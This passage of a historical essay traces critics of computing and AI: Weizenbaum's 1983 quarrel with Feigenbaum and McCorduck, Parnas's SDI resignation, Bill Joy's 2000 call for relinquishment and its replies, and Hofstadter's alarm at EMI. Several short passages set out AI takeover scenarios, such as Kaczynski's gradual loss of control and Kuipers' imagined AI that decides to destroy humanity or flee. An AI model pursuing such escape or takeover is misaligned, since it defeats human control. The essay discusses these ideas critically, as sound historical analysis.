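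Weizenbaum's letters grew darker. In 1977 he was trying not to become "a victim of my own skepticism". In 1978 he wrote that the world was getting worse exponentially while his efforts to help could grow only linearly, and in January 1984 he asked which holes in the dam a man with ten fingers should plug. Not all of this despair was about AI researchers. He was writing to a fellow pessimist, and he also wrote at length about the state of the country and the world.

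### The quarrel of 1983

In the early 1980s Japan's government and electronics companies began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason and understand language. In their book *The Fifth Generation*, Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had co-founded two AI companies, and the writer Pamela McCorduck urged the United States to match the project. Weizenbaum reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books on 27 October 1983.

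Weizenbaum began with a quiz based on Feigenbaum and McCorduck's claim that intellectuals who ignored the computer would end up "in a quaint museum of the intellect". He quoted the passage with the computer blanked out and invited readers to fill in "national socialism" and imagine Josef Goebbels saying it at the Berlin book burning of 1933. He added that the names of Marx, Pinochet or Stalin would also fit. The quiz proves very little, because warnings about being left behind sound much the same whatever is supposed to leave people behind.

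His other objections were better. The book described a "geriatric robot" that would bathe and feed old people and never tire of their stories. Weizenbaum pointed out that the robot would claim to enjoy the stories, so someone would have to program it to lie. The book also recommended mechanical doctors, saying that many patients found a terminal less disapproving than a physician. Weizenbaum wanted people to find out what had gone wrong between patients and doctors, and repair it, before they brought in a machine. He also noticed that the book promised "other compelling reasons" for an American project besides defence, but gave none in the remaining forty pages. He wrote that students at the AI laboratories should know that their work would almost certainly serve military ends.

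The magazine printed an exchange between Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Weizenbaum on 8 December. Feigenbaum and McCorduck called Weizenbaum "the Torquemada of computing", after the Spanish inquisitor, and said they were bored with having been his "favorite archfiends" for a decade. They joked that they had stopped work on the geriatric robot to build him an expert system, a program that applies specialist knowledge, to help him recognise an obvious joke. They also suggested filling the blank in his quiz with "reading and writing", which was a good answer. Weizenbaum had made this kind of reply easy by bringing up Goebbels. They did not answer him on military funding, or on his charge that they had cited a nonexistent argument by the mathematician John von Neumann.

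Weizenbaum answered that he and Feigenbaum had been friends for more than twenty years and that he had only praised Feigenbaum's research. He hardly knew McCorduck. It did not comfort him that the robot was a joke, because he thought even machines invented as jokes "can (and will) be created".

He was right about that. In her memoir, *This Could Be Important* (2019), McCorduck describes how roboticists later tried out Nursebot Pearl, a robot about four feet high that reminded old people to take their medicine, in nursing homes. Its inventor, Sebastian Thrun, had never heard of her joke. By then McCorduck was in her seventies, had watched friends struggle with badly trained home helpers, and wanted a robot herself. She argued that there would soon be far too few people to look after the old and the chronically ill. This is a serious answer to Weizenbaum that was missing from the 1983 letter.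 It does not address his complaint about lying, but a robot can remind people to take their pills without pretending to enjoy their stories.

### What the participants remembered

McCorduck's memoir appeared eleven years after Weizenbaum's death, so he could not reply to it, but older documents allow a check on some of it. She dated a long telephone call from him to 9 November 1979, which fits his mention of a call "about four years ago" in his letter of December 1983. Other details do not match. She remembered that the review's first paragraph compared her and Feigenbaum with Mussolini, Hitler and Pinochet. Of the three, only Pinochet appears in the printed opening, though this error does not undermine her complaint about such comparisons.

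Her account of his later views is further from the record. She wrote that by 1984 he was preaching that people should give up computers altogether. But he told Der Spiegel (1987) that he was writing his new book on a word processor and really missed his personal computer while it was in the workshop getting a hard disk. In *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985), an interview for MIT's student newspaper, he said that researchers should certainly work on computer-aided education, but he objected to experimenting on whole generations of schoolchildren.

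They also disagreed about Weizenbaum's motive for the review. McCorduck had suggested in *Machines Who Think* that he turned to moral criticism as his own research dried up. According to her, he demanded during their 1979 call to know who had told her that he would have given his right arm to have done a certain piece of AI work. She refused to say and asked whether the story was untrue, but he did not answer. She regarded the review as his revenge. Weizenbaum told the magazine's readers that the book had merited the review and that "no other factors were needed". He mentioned the call but not what they had argued about.

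Dertouzos supported McCorduck's theory. Over lunch in 1983, he told her that Weizenbaum's research had gone nowhere and that he had once believed only about ten percent of what he said. This is one colleague's opinion of another, reported by McCorduck, whom Weizenbaum had attacked in print. Even if Dertouzos was right about the career and Weizenbaum was disappointed, Weizenbaum could still have been right about robots that lie.

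In the memoir, they last met at a festival in Linz, Austria, in 1984. McCorduck told Weizenbaum, for the third time by her count, that the Nazis had murdered most of her husband's family. This time, she wrote, his face crumpled and he could only repeat the word "well". She thought he had collapsed psychologically because he had lost the moral superiority he had claimed for himself, but shame or sympathy would explain his reaction just as well.

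Weizenbaum continued to compare AI research with Nazism. In *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, an interview from around the end of the 1990s, Bernhard Pörksen said he did not understand the purpose of the analogy. Weizenbaum had accused the roboticist Hans Moravec, who hoped to copy human minds into machines, of seeking a "final solution" for humanity. He explained that people find it easier to be cruel to those they have learned to see as vermin, and that calling people machines might have the same effect. He said he did not think Moravec was a Nazi. He could have made this claim about how language affects conduct without the comparison, which gave his opponents a reason to stop listening.

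Weizenbaum's accounts of his own change of mind are also inconsistent. In his 1976 book he traced it to people's reactions to ELIZA. In 1985 he told ben-Aaron that it came after about ten years at MIT, through the civil rights movement, the Vietnam War and his knowledge of how German academics had behaved under Hitler. He said that when he helped design a computer system for the Bank of America in the 1950s, he never thought to worry about its social effects. But Loeb found that at a RAND Corporation symposium in 1965, Weizenbaum was already calling computers "potentially dangerous instruments" and urging his colleagues to learn to say "I will not do this". So he had moral doubts well before the change he described to ben-Aaron, although they may have become more political later.

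### Computer professionals organise

At the same symposium, Weizenbaum predicted that computer people would one day publish a bulletin with a clock showing five minutes to midnight, as the atomic scientists did. Some of them organised within a few years, before his book came out. According to The Outline, computer industry workers who opposed the Vietnam War founded Computer People for Peace in 1968 or 1969.

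A larger group, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), followed in 1982. Its founders, computer scientists from Stanford and Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, had begun an online discussion in October 1981, according to Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007* (2025). *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) describes them as people alarmed about nuclear war who modelled the group on an existing association of physicians. One founder, Severo Ornstein, had worked on an air defence system early in his career.

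The biographical sketch accompanying Pörksen's interview credits Weizenbaum with co-founding both CPSR and its West German counterpart, the Forum of Computer Scientists for Peace and Social Responsibility. This probably overstates his role in CPSR. He was certainly an ally, but the group began in Palo Alto, he worked at MIT, and the known founders had their own reasons for starting it. The sketch does not explain what he did for the German group.

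CPSR's members disagreed about how to put their case. Lucy Suchman, an early leader, asked whether they should say that military computing was wrong or that it would not work. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, wanted to concentrate on the limits of computers. In 1984 Suchman, Smith and Ornstein combined the approaches in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They argued that because AI systems, like all computer systems, may act inappropriately in situations nobody has anticipated, people should not use them to make decisions that could have devastating consequences.

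This criticism drew a moral conclusion from a claim about feasibility, so an engineer could accept it without sharing Weizenbaum's views on love, grief or the limits of science. CPSR's membership reached 3,100 in the late 1980s, in 21 chapters. But Finn and DuPont found that warnings about unreliable software lost force as the Cold War ended. CPSR turned towards civil liberties online, with the help of a $275,000 donation from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and adopted some of Silicon Valley's enthusiasm for spreading computers everywhere. Its membership had fallen to 1,800 by 1995, and it dissolved in 2013.

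Weizenbaum kept to moral language. He told ben-Aaron that instead of saying computers were involved in defence, people should say they were involved in "killing people". In a 1986 talk to computer professionals, quoted in *Dear "Computer Professionals", this is for YOU* (2022), he accused the field of "an enormous affection for euphemism", such as saying that computers "understand" and "decide". When ben-Aaron asked whether younger computer scientists shared his concerns, Weizenbaum said he did not know but suspected they did not, because otherwise progress would have been slower. This does not follow, since a laboratory can often replace the few people who refuse.

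### Parnas and missile defence

The best-known refusal of the decade came from David Parnas, a software engineer at the University of Victoria in Canada who had no objection to military work. In March 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a system to destroy nuclear missiles in flight. Two years later the Pentagon hired Parnas, at $1,000 a day, to serve on a panel advising on the system's computing. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and submitted eight short essays with his letter.

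*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) began by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. A small change in the load on a bridge normally produces a small change in how far it bends, so engineers can test a few cases and use mathematics to cover those in between. A program has an enormous number of separate states, and a tiny change in its input can produce a completely different result. Programmers therefore find many errors only by running the program in realistic conditions, and then fix them. Parnas had seen debugging notes on the walls of army trucks that carried computers in Vietnam.

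This method would not work for missile defence. Nobody could test the system realistically without a nuclear war, and the war would be over before anyone could fix a fault. The programmers could not know in advance how the enemy's missiles and decoys would behave, or which of their own computers would survive. Parnas concluded that nobody could ever be confident that the software would work, although he did not claim that it was bound to fail. In his view, nuclear weapons would therefore remain as much of a threat as before.

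He insisted that this was not a political judgment, and that he had consulted on defence projects for years. His argument therefore owes little to Weizenbaum, who held that computers ought not to do certain things even if they could. Bowyer (2002) records that the two men nevertheless argued against the project together in a debate at MIT, where Danny Cohen, the chairman of the advisory panel, was one of the two speakers for it. Dertouzos moderated. CPSR's Boston chapter made a video of the debate, and the critic Jacky recalls that the national press reported on it.

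In a letter drafted a month after the resignation, John McCarthy (1985) wrote that scientists who called reliable SDI software impossible were "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against the project. Nine years earlier, he had similarly explained Weizenbaum's book by its politics. The charge fits Parnas badly, because he had studied software engineering for more than twenty years and had worked for over eight of them on programs for military aircraft. It may have been fairer to others, since opponents of the arms race welcomed a technical reason to oppose SDI.

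Parnas came to describe his decision in moral terms. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), he told *Peace Magazine* that he felt the public was being misled and did not want to take part in a fraud. He explained himself to German computer scientists in *Warum ich an SDI nicht mitarbeite* ("Why I am not working on SDI", 1987), an essay on professional responsibility. He was appealing to a duty of honesty, under which an engineer must not take money for something he believes cannot do what its sponsors promise. Because this duty does not depend on opposing weapons, people who want missile defence can accept it too, but it gives an engineer no grounds for refusing to work on a weapon that works.

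The United States never built the system, but the project also faced enormous costs and the Cold War ended, so this is not clearly a case of people acting on a warning. Parnas did act on his own conclusion. Strategic Computing, the Pentagon's parallel programme of research on military AI, went ahead with broad support from computer scientists and cost about a billion dollars over the decade to 1993.

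### Therapy by chatbot

People now talk to chatbots about their troubles, and some treat this as a kind of therapy. The New Republic reports that the OpenAI employee's remark about feeling heard by ChatGPT reminded some observers of ELIZA. The term "ELIZA effect", for people's readiness to see human qualities in a program, also comes from Weizenbaum's work. He has clearly influenced how people discuss chatbots, but his influence on the rules for them is harder to show.

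A legislature might reserve therapy for people because chatbots hold no licence, because they sometimes give dangerous advice, or because patients need someone to hold responsible. These are good reasons, but lawmakers could reach them without having heard of Weizenbaum. They would also weaken if chatbots became safer and someone agreed to answer for their mistakes, whereas Weizenbaum's fear about how patients would see themselves would not. Such a law agrees with his warning, but it derives from it only if the lawmakers adopted that reason or at least learned of the problem from him.

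A company's policy against emotional reliance on its chatbot comes closer to Weizenbaum's concern, because it addresses how conversations affect the user as well as the quality of the answers. But the company still offers those conversations, and Weizenbaum did not want anyone to build a machine psychotherapist at all.

Weizenbaum would also have worried about rules that let human professionals use AI as an assistant. In the *Spiegel* interview he imagined a country doctor who knows all his patients by name. The doctor buys a diagnostic program because he feels he owes his patients all the help available. A year or two later he notices that he has lost interest in them, because he mostly serves the program. Klaus Haefner, the computer scientist who debated him, replied that such programs might free the doctor from routine examinations and leave him more time for patients. Which of these happens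 probably depends on whether the doctor gets to keep the time saved.

McCorduck made the hardest objection to Weizenbaum's position. The patients whom Kenneth Colby hoped to help with a computer were lucky if they saw a psychiatrist once a month, and she thought that insisting on human therapists left many with no therapy at all. Weizenbaum's reply can be inferred from what he said about banks. He told ben-Aaron that if banks had not had computers to process their growing piles of cheques, they might have had to decentralise. Computers let them avoid that change, and by the same reasoning, a chatbot that shortens the waiting list for therapy also makes it less urgent to train and pay more therapists. This is a reason for health services to keep hiring therapists, but someone who needs help this week may still be better off with the chatbot.

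## Bill Joy's call to stop some research, and the replies

Weizenbaum thought some uses of computers would be wrong even if the machines worked perfectly. Bill Joy made no such objection to the technologies he wrote about in 2000. He expected them to cure diseases and lengthen lives, but feared they would also allow a few people, or a single accident, to kill nearly everyone.

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, which *Wired* published in April 2000, Joy traced his worry to a conversation in a hotel bar in autumn 1998. He was sitting with John Searle when the inventor Ray Kurzweil joined them and said that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle answered that this couldn't happen because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had regarded conscious robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil, who had invented a reading machine for the blind.

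Kurzweil gave Joy part of a forthcoming book, where Joy found a passage describing how people could lose control of machines without the machines revolting. In this scenario, as society grew more complex, people would leave more decisions to machines because the machines made better ones, until turning them off "would amount to suicide". On the next page Joy learned that the writer was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured Joy's friend, the computer scientist David Gelernter. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

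Joy took his worries to Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, who told him that people would merge with robots gradually and get used to it. Hillis was probably right about how people adapt, but this is little comfort to anyone worried by Kaczynski's scenario, in which people lose control because they get used to each step.

### From self-replication to relinquishment

Joy's main argument was about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. He thought they differed from nuclear weapons in two ways. Engineered organisms, tiny machines and robots might all copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. These technologies would also require only knowledge, which individuals and small groups could obtain, while a bomb-maker needs rare materials and closely guarded information. Joy called the result "knowledge-enabled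 mass destruction". Companies were developing the technologies for profit, so governments could not keep the work inside a few secret laboratories.

Joy took his nanotechnology example from Eric Drexler, who had imagined "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost any product cheaply. Drexler warned that tough artificial bacteria could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days, a danger specialists called "gray goo". He proposed a shield of other tiny machines that would work like an immune system. Joy objected that the shield might attack the living world itself, as immune systems sometimes attack the body. He thought defences against robots and engineered diseases would take too long to build and would be just as dangerous. He concluded that the only realistic choice left was relinquishment.

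The argument fits genetic engineering best, because viruses already copy themselves and a small laboratory can work with them. It fits robots less well. For robots, Joy relied mostly on the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected superior robots to out-compete people for energy and space, much as northern mammals had displaced South America's marsupials. That danger doesn't require a terrorist, and the robots would come from large industries rather than small groups. Joy also underrated the danger from software. He wrote that copying in a computer network could at worst disable machines or the network, but an intelligent program could copy itself as easily as a computer virus does, without anyone building a robot.

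Joy never listed the research he wanted people to give up. He sometimes seemed to mean whole fields, and sometimes only "certain" technologies within them. Weizenbaum had been similarly unclear when he told readers to renounce work with unforeseeable side effects.

### Oppenheimer and biological weapons

Joy wanted his readers to learn from the physicists who built the atomic bomb. They had begun because Hitler might build one first. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, some of them thought the work should perhaps stop, but their leader, Robert Oppenheimer, argued for continuing so that the new United Nations would know about atomic weapons. Joy found this reason strange and thought the project probably continued because it had built up momentum and the first test was near. The physicists had worried that the test might set fire to the atmosphere, but they went ahead after a revised calculation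 put the chance at three in a million.

After the war, Oppenheimer helped write a proposal that nations hand their nuclear weapons work to an international agency. A version of it failed at the United Nations, and by 1955 both the United States and the Soviet Union had tested hydrogen bombs. Joy concluded that people have to set limits before a technology exists. He wrote that the Pugwash conferences, where scientists discuss arms control, began about 15 years too late, in 1957.

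This history is good evidence that a project can continue after its original purpose is gone. It is weaker evidence that researchers can prevent a danger by stopping, because the Soviet Union already had its own bomb project in 1945 and might well have continued alone.

Joy took hope from the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. The government had realised that these weapons would be hard to invent but easy for hostile states and terrorists to copy. An international ban followed in 1972. Joy did not mention that the Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. The United States had also given up only a kind of weapon, and biologists went on studying dangerous microbes to treat disease. The precedent therefore supports banning particular products better than limiting knowledge.

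Joy saw part of this difficulty. He admitted that the new technologies did not divide clearly into civilian and military uses, so inspectors would have to check private companies on an unprecedented scale, and he expected strong resistance from people who valued their privacy and trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations, even if they suffered badly for it. Unlike Parnas, who had given up his own post, Joy was mainly asking other people to give something up. He continued his own work on making software more reliable, but wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop if he came to believe it made the world more dangerous.

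### How much should researchers give up?

Kurzweil agreed with Joy about most of the dangers and had helped bring them to his attention. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he wrote that he often defended Joy against commentators who thought the technologies were impossible. But he thought giving up a field as broad as nanotechnology was unworkable. Nobody could cancel it, because engineers in many industries were making things smaller for many reasons. He argued that a ban would drive the work underground and leave terrorists with a monopoly on the expertise. It would also deprive people with cancer of treatments that depend on the same knowledge as weapons do. To show how closely benefits and risks are connected, Kurzweil quoted Kaczynski, who had argued that nobody could keep modern medicine and discard the rest of the technological system.

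Kurzweil preferred what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, proposed that nanotechnologists should not build devices that could copy themselves in a natural environment. The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle had designed a "broadcast architecture", in which a device would have to fetch the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server, so whoever controlled the server could stop the copying. Kurzweil also wanted regulators, new defensive technologies and computer-assisted surveillance by the police.

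These rules specify what an engineer should not build, which Joy had failed to do. But Kurzweil acknowledged that Merkle's design, his best safeguard, was impossible in biology. He also expected routine biology laboratories to be able to make a pathogen worse than an atomic bomb before nanotechnologists could make anything comparable.

Kurzweil took some comfort from the example of computer viruses, which also copy themselves but, by his estimate, did less than a thousandth as much harm as computers and networks did good. A defence that stops nearly every virus is good enough when the worst result is a week of lost work, but it might not be good enough against a disease that could kill millions. He expected people to respond much more vigorously to lethal threats, which is plausible, but they may not do so until after the first attack.

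The philosopher Max More was much angrier. He led the Extropy Institute, which promoted the use of technology to overcome human limits. In the institute's essay *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), which he also announced to the press, he accused Joy of a "public show of ignorance". He complained that Joy had frightened the public without studying the work of people who had spent years on these problems, and had given the Foresight Institute no credit for planning against the dangers.

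The charge is partly fair. Joy called some of Drexler's safeguards naive but discussed only the shield, and he ignored Merkle's design. But he had spoken at the institute's 1989 conference, quoted Drexler's warnings at length and described why Drexler founded the institute. Careless reading also led More to write that Joy had overheard Kurzweil talking to Moravec, when Kurzweil was talking to Searle. Joy had anticipated such complaints. He wrote that people who knew about the dangers told him his worries were nothing new and that universities were full of bioethicists who studied them. He thought these people treated awareness of a danger as a sufficient response.

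More's argument about rivals was more persuasive. He thought six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised wealth, health and military power. If only responsible people stopped, they would disarm themselves, so he wanted open societies to move faster and develop defences first. This is a serious objection to stopping alone, but moving faster helps only if the defences arrive before the weapons, and each advance gives less careful people something to copy.

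He also disagreed with Joy about what matters. He described ageing and death as a serial extinction of humanity, one person at a time, and thought it indefensible to delay technologies that might end them. He wrote that even if relinquishment improved humanity's chances of survival, it might not be the most ethical choice, because mere survival was not enough. Many people who want cures for disease would reject that last claim, since nobody can benefit from a cure if humanity has died out.

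### Society as a brake

John Seely Brown directed Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, where Drexler and Merkle had worked on simulations of molecular machines. He and the social researcher Paul Duguid thought Joy's forecast left out how people would respond to new technology. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they compared him with the forecasters of the 1950s who expected a nuclear generator in every home, before protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties greatly slowed the spread of nuclear power.

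Brown and Duguid developed the argument in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). Nuclear experts had predicted as late as 1974 that the United States would have some 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it had only about 100. Genetically modified food had also seemed unstoppable until consumers and activists turned against it. The company that licensed StarLink, a modified corn, earned less than $1 million from it and was spending hundreds of millions to deal with contaminated crops. They concluded that forecasters who look only at a technology cannot tell how far it will spread.

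This is a good argument against treating Joy's future as inevitable. But the nuclear example also supports Joy, because the same protests and treaties did not stop governments from building tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. Ordinary people had more influence over the price and location of power stations than over secret military work. They also had time to learn from the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, whereas Joy was worried about accidents that nobody would survive.

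Brown and Duguid also argued that nothing replicates in isolation, because organisms and machines need energy, materials and suitable surroundings. Merkle had said that artificial replicators worked only in carefully controlled conditions. People can therefore limit replication by changing the surroundings, as they did with sanitation and quarantine. This was a strong reply to the fear of gray goo, because early assemblers would be fragile.

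This reply was weaker against an engineered disease, which would find a suitable environment in human bodies. Brown and Duguid pointed out that a virus that kills too efficiently destroys its own means of reproduction. That makes the virus less likely to last, but someone who wanted to kill many people would not need it to.

Brown and Duguid also warned that exaggerating threats does harm. Thomas Malthus had calculated that population would grow 256-fold by 2000 while food production grew only ninefold. Population grew about sixfold and food production kept pace, but his forecast had helped justify harsh laws against the poor. Brown and Duguid feared that exaggerating the new dangers might lead people to treat civil liberties as expendable. This was a reasonable concern, since Joy's plan required inspectors everywhere.

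In the shorter article, Brown and Duguid suggested that Malthus had helped prevent the future he predicted, because people act once they have been warned. They were grateful to Joy for raising the alarm. If warnings work this way, a prediction that fails may still have been worth making. But its failure alone doesn't show that the warning worked, and farmers would probably have grown more food even if Malthus had never written.

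### Replies from people who worked on AI

Brown and Duguid thought computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the language, learning and common sense of a five-year-old. They reported that experts at a conference on humanoid robots in 2000 had rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings on a scale from zero to five, and that their collective answer was zero. Jim Davies made a related objection in a letter to *Wired*, which he reproduced in *Letters to the Editor*. Joy had assumed that enough computing power would make intelligent robots possible by 2030, but Davies thought the bottleneck was people's understanding of intelligence, since much advanced research did not even need the full power of existing computers.

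These judgments were sensible in 2000, but later progress has undermined them. Computer scientists now train programs on vast amounts of text, and the programs converse fluently and write software. Greater computing power contributed a great deal to this, and engineers did it without first working out how intelligence works. Joy's date of 2030 was more accurate than most of his critics thought, although he expected the hardware to come from molecular electronics, which never replaced ordinary chips.

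*Not By Reason Alone*, a 2000 column in MIT Technology Review, rejected a halt on different grounds, arguing that nobody can predict what a technology will lead to. Engineers built the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, to share expensive machines and did not foresee what people would do with it. Radar came from war and became essential to air travel. People could not even agree whether cars had been good for society, so the column called it arrogant to choose in advance which knowledge to forgo. Such results are hard to predict, but that also prevents anyone from being confident that a technology is safe. The column recommended staying alert and stopping when danger was imminent, whereas Joy had argued that a breakthrough in self-replication might come too suddenly for that.

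Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, thought that Joy's reasoning about robots failed. He doubted that a human mind was a kind of software, as the talk of moving people into robots assumed. He also thought that half a century of failed attempts to build a machine with human abilities gave reason to doubt that anyone could. He supported this second argument by observing that no machine could converse as well as a sharp toddler. That observation is now out of date, but his case against Joy did not depend on the argument it supported.

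Bringsjord took immoral robots seriously. In *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!* (2006), slides for a talk, he asked how people could ensure that robots in hospitals and on battlefields behaved ethically, and summed up Joy's answer as "We can't". Bringsjord proposed that people choose an ethical code, translate it into deontic logic, a formal language for what is permitted, forbidden and obligatory, and program a computer to reason in that language. The robot would be allowed to perform an action only if the computer could prove that the code permitted it.

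Bringsjord imagined an intensive care unit in 2020 with two robots. One patient was on life support, and another was stable but badly needed an expensive drug. The robots could switch off the life support or delay the drug, and the code had to rule out both. He admitted that people would have to help with the proofs because machines were "such dim reasoners".

A proof of this kind would be useful, but it would cover only what the programmers had managed to express in the code. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected in *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics* that an intelligent machine must learn its own model of the world from experience, and that this model was liable to override ethical rules written as logic. He also complained that the symposium neglected practical problems such as mass unemployment, and that Bringsjord had raised Joy's concerns only to rebut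 them. Bringsjord's method has another limit that bears directly on Joy's argument, because a terrorist who owned a robot would choose its ethical code, and the robot could then prove that the code permitted murder. Bringsjord himself thought people should fear what some humans might do with robots more than the robots themselves.

Benjamin Kuipers, who as a graduate student had objected to the tone of Weizenbaum's book, agreed with Joy more than most did. He wrote in *The End of the World*, a reading list on his university web page, that he thought the threat was real. He was optimistic that solutions existed and believed computer scientists had a responsibility to be informed.

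He explained what frightened him in *What about the Singularity?* (2006). He imagined that his laboratory built an AI with human abilities at noon one Friday, and that everyone left to celebrate without shutting down the computers. If the AI worked a million times as fast as a person, it would have done more than 8,200 years of thinking by noon on Monday, and it might have decided to destroy humanity or to leave.

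Kuipers did not worry much about this, because he thought the machine would probably have gone insane from boredom. This is weak reassurance, since boredom is a human trait that an AI might not share. The machine's speed is also only an assumption. Electronic parts switch much faster than brain cells, but a computer might need so many steps for one thought that it thought no faster than a person. Kuipers had nonetheless conceded the main point, and he went on working in AI.

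### Did technologists ignore him?

In 2001 Joy suggested that people in the industry had been too busy with share offerings to respond to his warning. This may explain why some executives kept quiet in early 2000, but it does not fit the record well. Brown and Duguid replied on 13 April, More in May and Kurzweil in October. Joy also debated the future of robots at a Stanford symposium that April. The technology share boom collapsed soon after his essay appeared, which should have left people more time to answer.

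*Wired* printed responses from 85 readers in July. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a message to an email list whose members had attacked Joy, described most of them as generally favourable. The report is more believable because its writer was disappointed by this. The science fiction writer Bruce Sterling praised Joy for speaking up like a responsible adult. The novelist Vernor Vinge liked Kurzweil's idea of narrow limits, but thought a ban was probably bad if its enforcers had to keep the forbidden technology.

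Some who disagreed with Joy still wanted scientists to discuss the questions he raised. Karin (2000), who directed a national supercomputing partnership, rejected most of his analysis but wrote that scientists who left such questions to politicians and pundits would be shirking a duty. He asked why Joy had picked only three technologies when computers already raised hard problems. His example was that vets were putting identity chips in pets, and someone might next propose putting them in children.

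Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote in *Re: Bill Joy again*, an email from around the beginning of 2001, that the threats were "more or less real" but the remedies were unworkable. More than twenty years later, he called for a worldwide halt to training the largest AI systems.

Kurzweil thought Joy's warnings attracted attention because Joy was a leading technologist, and compared him with George Soros, the financier who criticized capitalism. *I believe Bill Joy is wrong*, a column in IT World Canada, expressed the greatest regard for Joy's intellect but called his concerns too apocalyptic. Around 2012, an engineering class at Oregon State University used *Discussion Questions for “Why the Future Doesn't Need Us”*, which asked what authority Joy had to write on technology. People responded mostly by writing and teaching,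 and none of these replies came from a researcher who had stopped a project.

The response in nanotechnology was more organised. The US government was setting up a national research programme in 2000, and that September the National Science Foundation held a workshop on the field's effects on society. In 2003 Congress passed a law that made studies of these effects part of the programme. The law also ordered an inquiry into responsible development, including self-replicating machines, their release into the environment and the use of nanotechnology to develop AI. These topics are very close to Joy's questions, but Drexler had raised many of them in 1986 and the Human Genome Project had funded ethics research since 1990, so the funders had other reasons to act and a model to follow.

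AI had no comparable programme in those years, and its main professional society did not convene a panel on long-term concerns until 2008. This may be partly because nanotechnology researchers were seeking a large public budget for a new field soon after the dispute over genetically modified food, whereas AI was an old field that few people expected to succeed soon. The nanotechnology funders responded to the warning without stopping the main research.

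### Joy's dangers a quarter of a century later

Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, but nobody has built one, and gray goo remains hypothetical. Intelligent machines have come much nearer, though mainly as software in data centres rather than as robots that build copies of themselves, so Kaczynski's passage about people gradually coming to depend on machines describes the present better than Moravec's passage about competing species.

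Genetic engineering has also become cheaper and more precise, and AI may now supply some of the knowledge that Joy feared. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A novice would still need materials, equipment and practical skill as well as knowledge.

Biologists have since tried something close to what Kurzweil recommended. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. Immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread without natural enemies. Some of the scientists had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that goal, but continued other research on synthetic cells.

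## Douglas Hofstadter's alarm and how AI researchers took it

Douglas Hofstadter worried about what AI might reveal about people, whereas Joy had worried about what people and machines might do with new technologies. Hofstadter feared that if a simple program could write music as moving as Chopin's, creativity and emotion were much shallower than he had believed. He also feared that machines would soon be so far ahead of people that we would hardly matter. Making machines safer would not have removed his fear about creativity, because even a perfectly obedient program that composed like Chopin would have upset him.

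Hofstadter never thought AI was impossible. In the podcast interview *Doug Hofstadter* (2023), he told Amy Jo Kim that as a boy he had read a book about the brain while thinking of his youngest sister, who had brain damage. He wondered how a physical object could support a self. Part of his answer came from the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 found a way to code mathematical statements as numbers. A statement about numbers could then also mean that the statement itself had no proof. Hofstadter thought a self arises in a similar way, when a brain forms a model of itself. He called this a "strange loop", and it was the central idea of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979).

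He also thought that intelligence consisted largely of making analogies. In one of his puzzles, abc changes to abd, and the solver must change xyz in the same way. The obvious rule is to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, but no letter follows z. A clever solver may notice that xyz is a kind of mirror image of abc, change the first letter to the one before it, and answer wyz. Hofstadter thought computers were so rigid that it would take hundreds of years to give them anything like this fluidity.

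### Chess and Chopin

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could do nothing but play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves. Hofstadter took this fairly calmly at first. He wrote that chess had turned out to be more mechanical than people realised, just as arithmetic had, and that neither discovery lowered human dignity.

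Hofstadter had written in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that no program would compose anything beautiful until it had emotions as complex as a person's, and he later said he would have staked his life on this. In the 1990s he came across Experiments in Musical Intelligence (EMI), a program by the composer David Cope. It broke a composer's scores into short fragments and recombined them in ways that preserved the composer's habits. Hofstadter played one of its Chopin-style mazurkas on his piano and was deeply troubled by how much it sounded like real music.

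Hofstadter tried an experiment at the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York. A pianist played a little-known mazurka by Chopin and one by EMI, and Hofstadter asked the audience, which included teachers of composition and music theory, to say which was which. Many of the teachers got it wrong. One listener thought the first piece, which was the one by Chopin, had charm but lacked Chopin's invention, and that the second was clearly genuine.

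The result showed that trained musicians could hear depth in a piece that nobody had put any feeling into, and this disturbed Hofstadter. He told his former student Melanie Mitchell that if a small chip could trivialise minds like Chopin's, it would destroy his sense of what humanity was about. The comparison used one pair of pieces, and EMI had Chopin's own scores to work from. Imitating a style is much easier than inventing one, so the result does not show that Chopin's mind was a simple mechanism.

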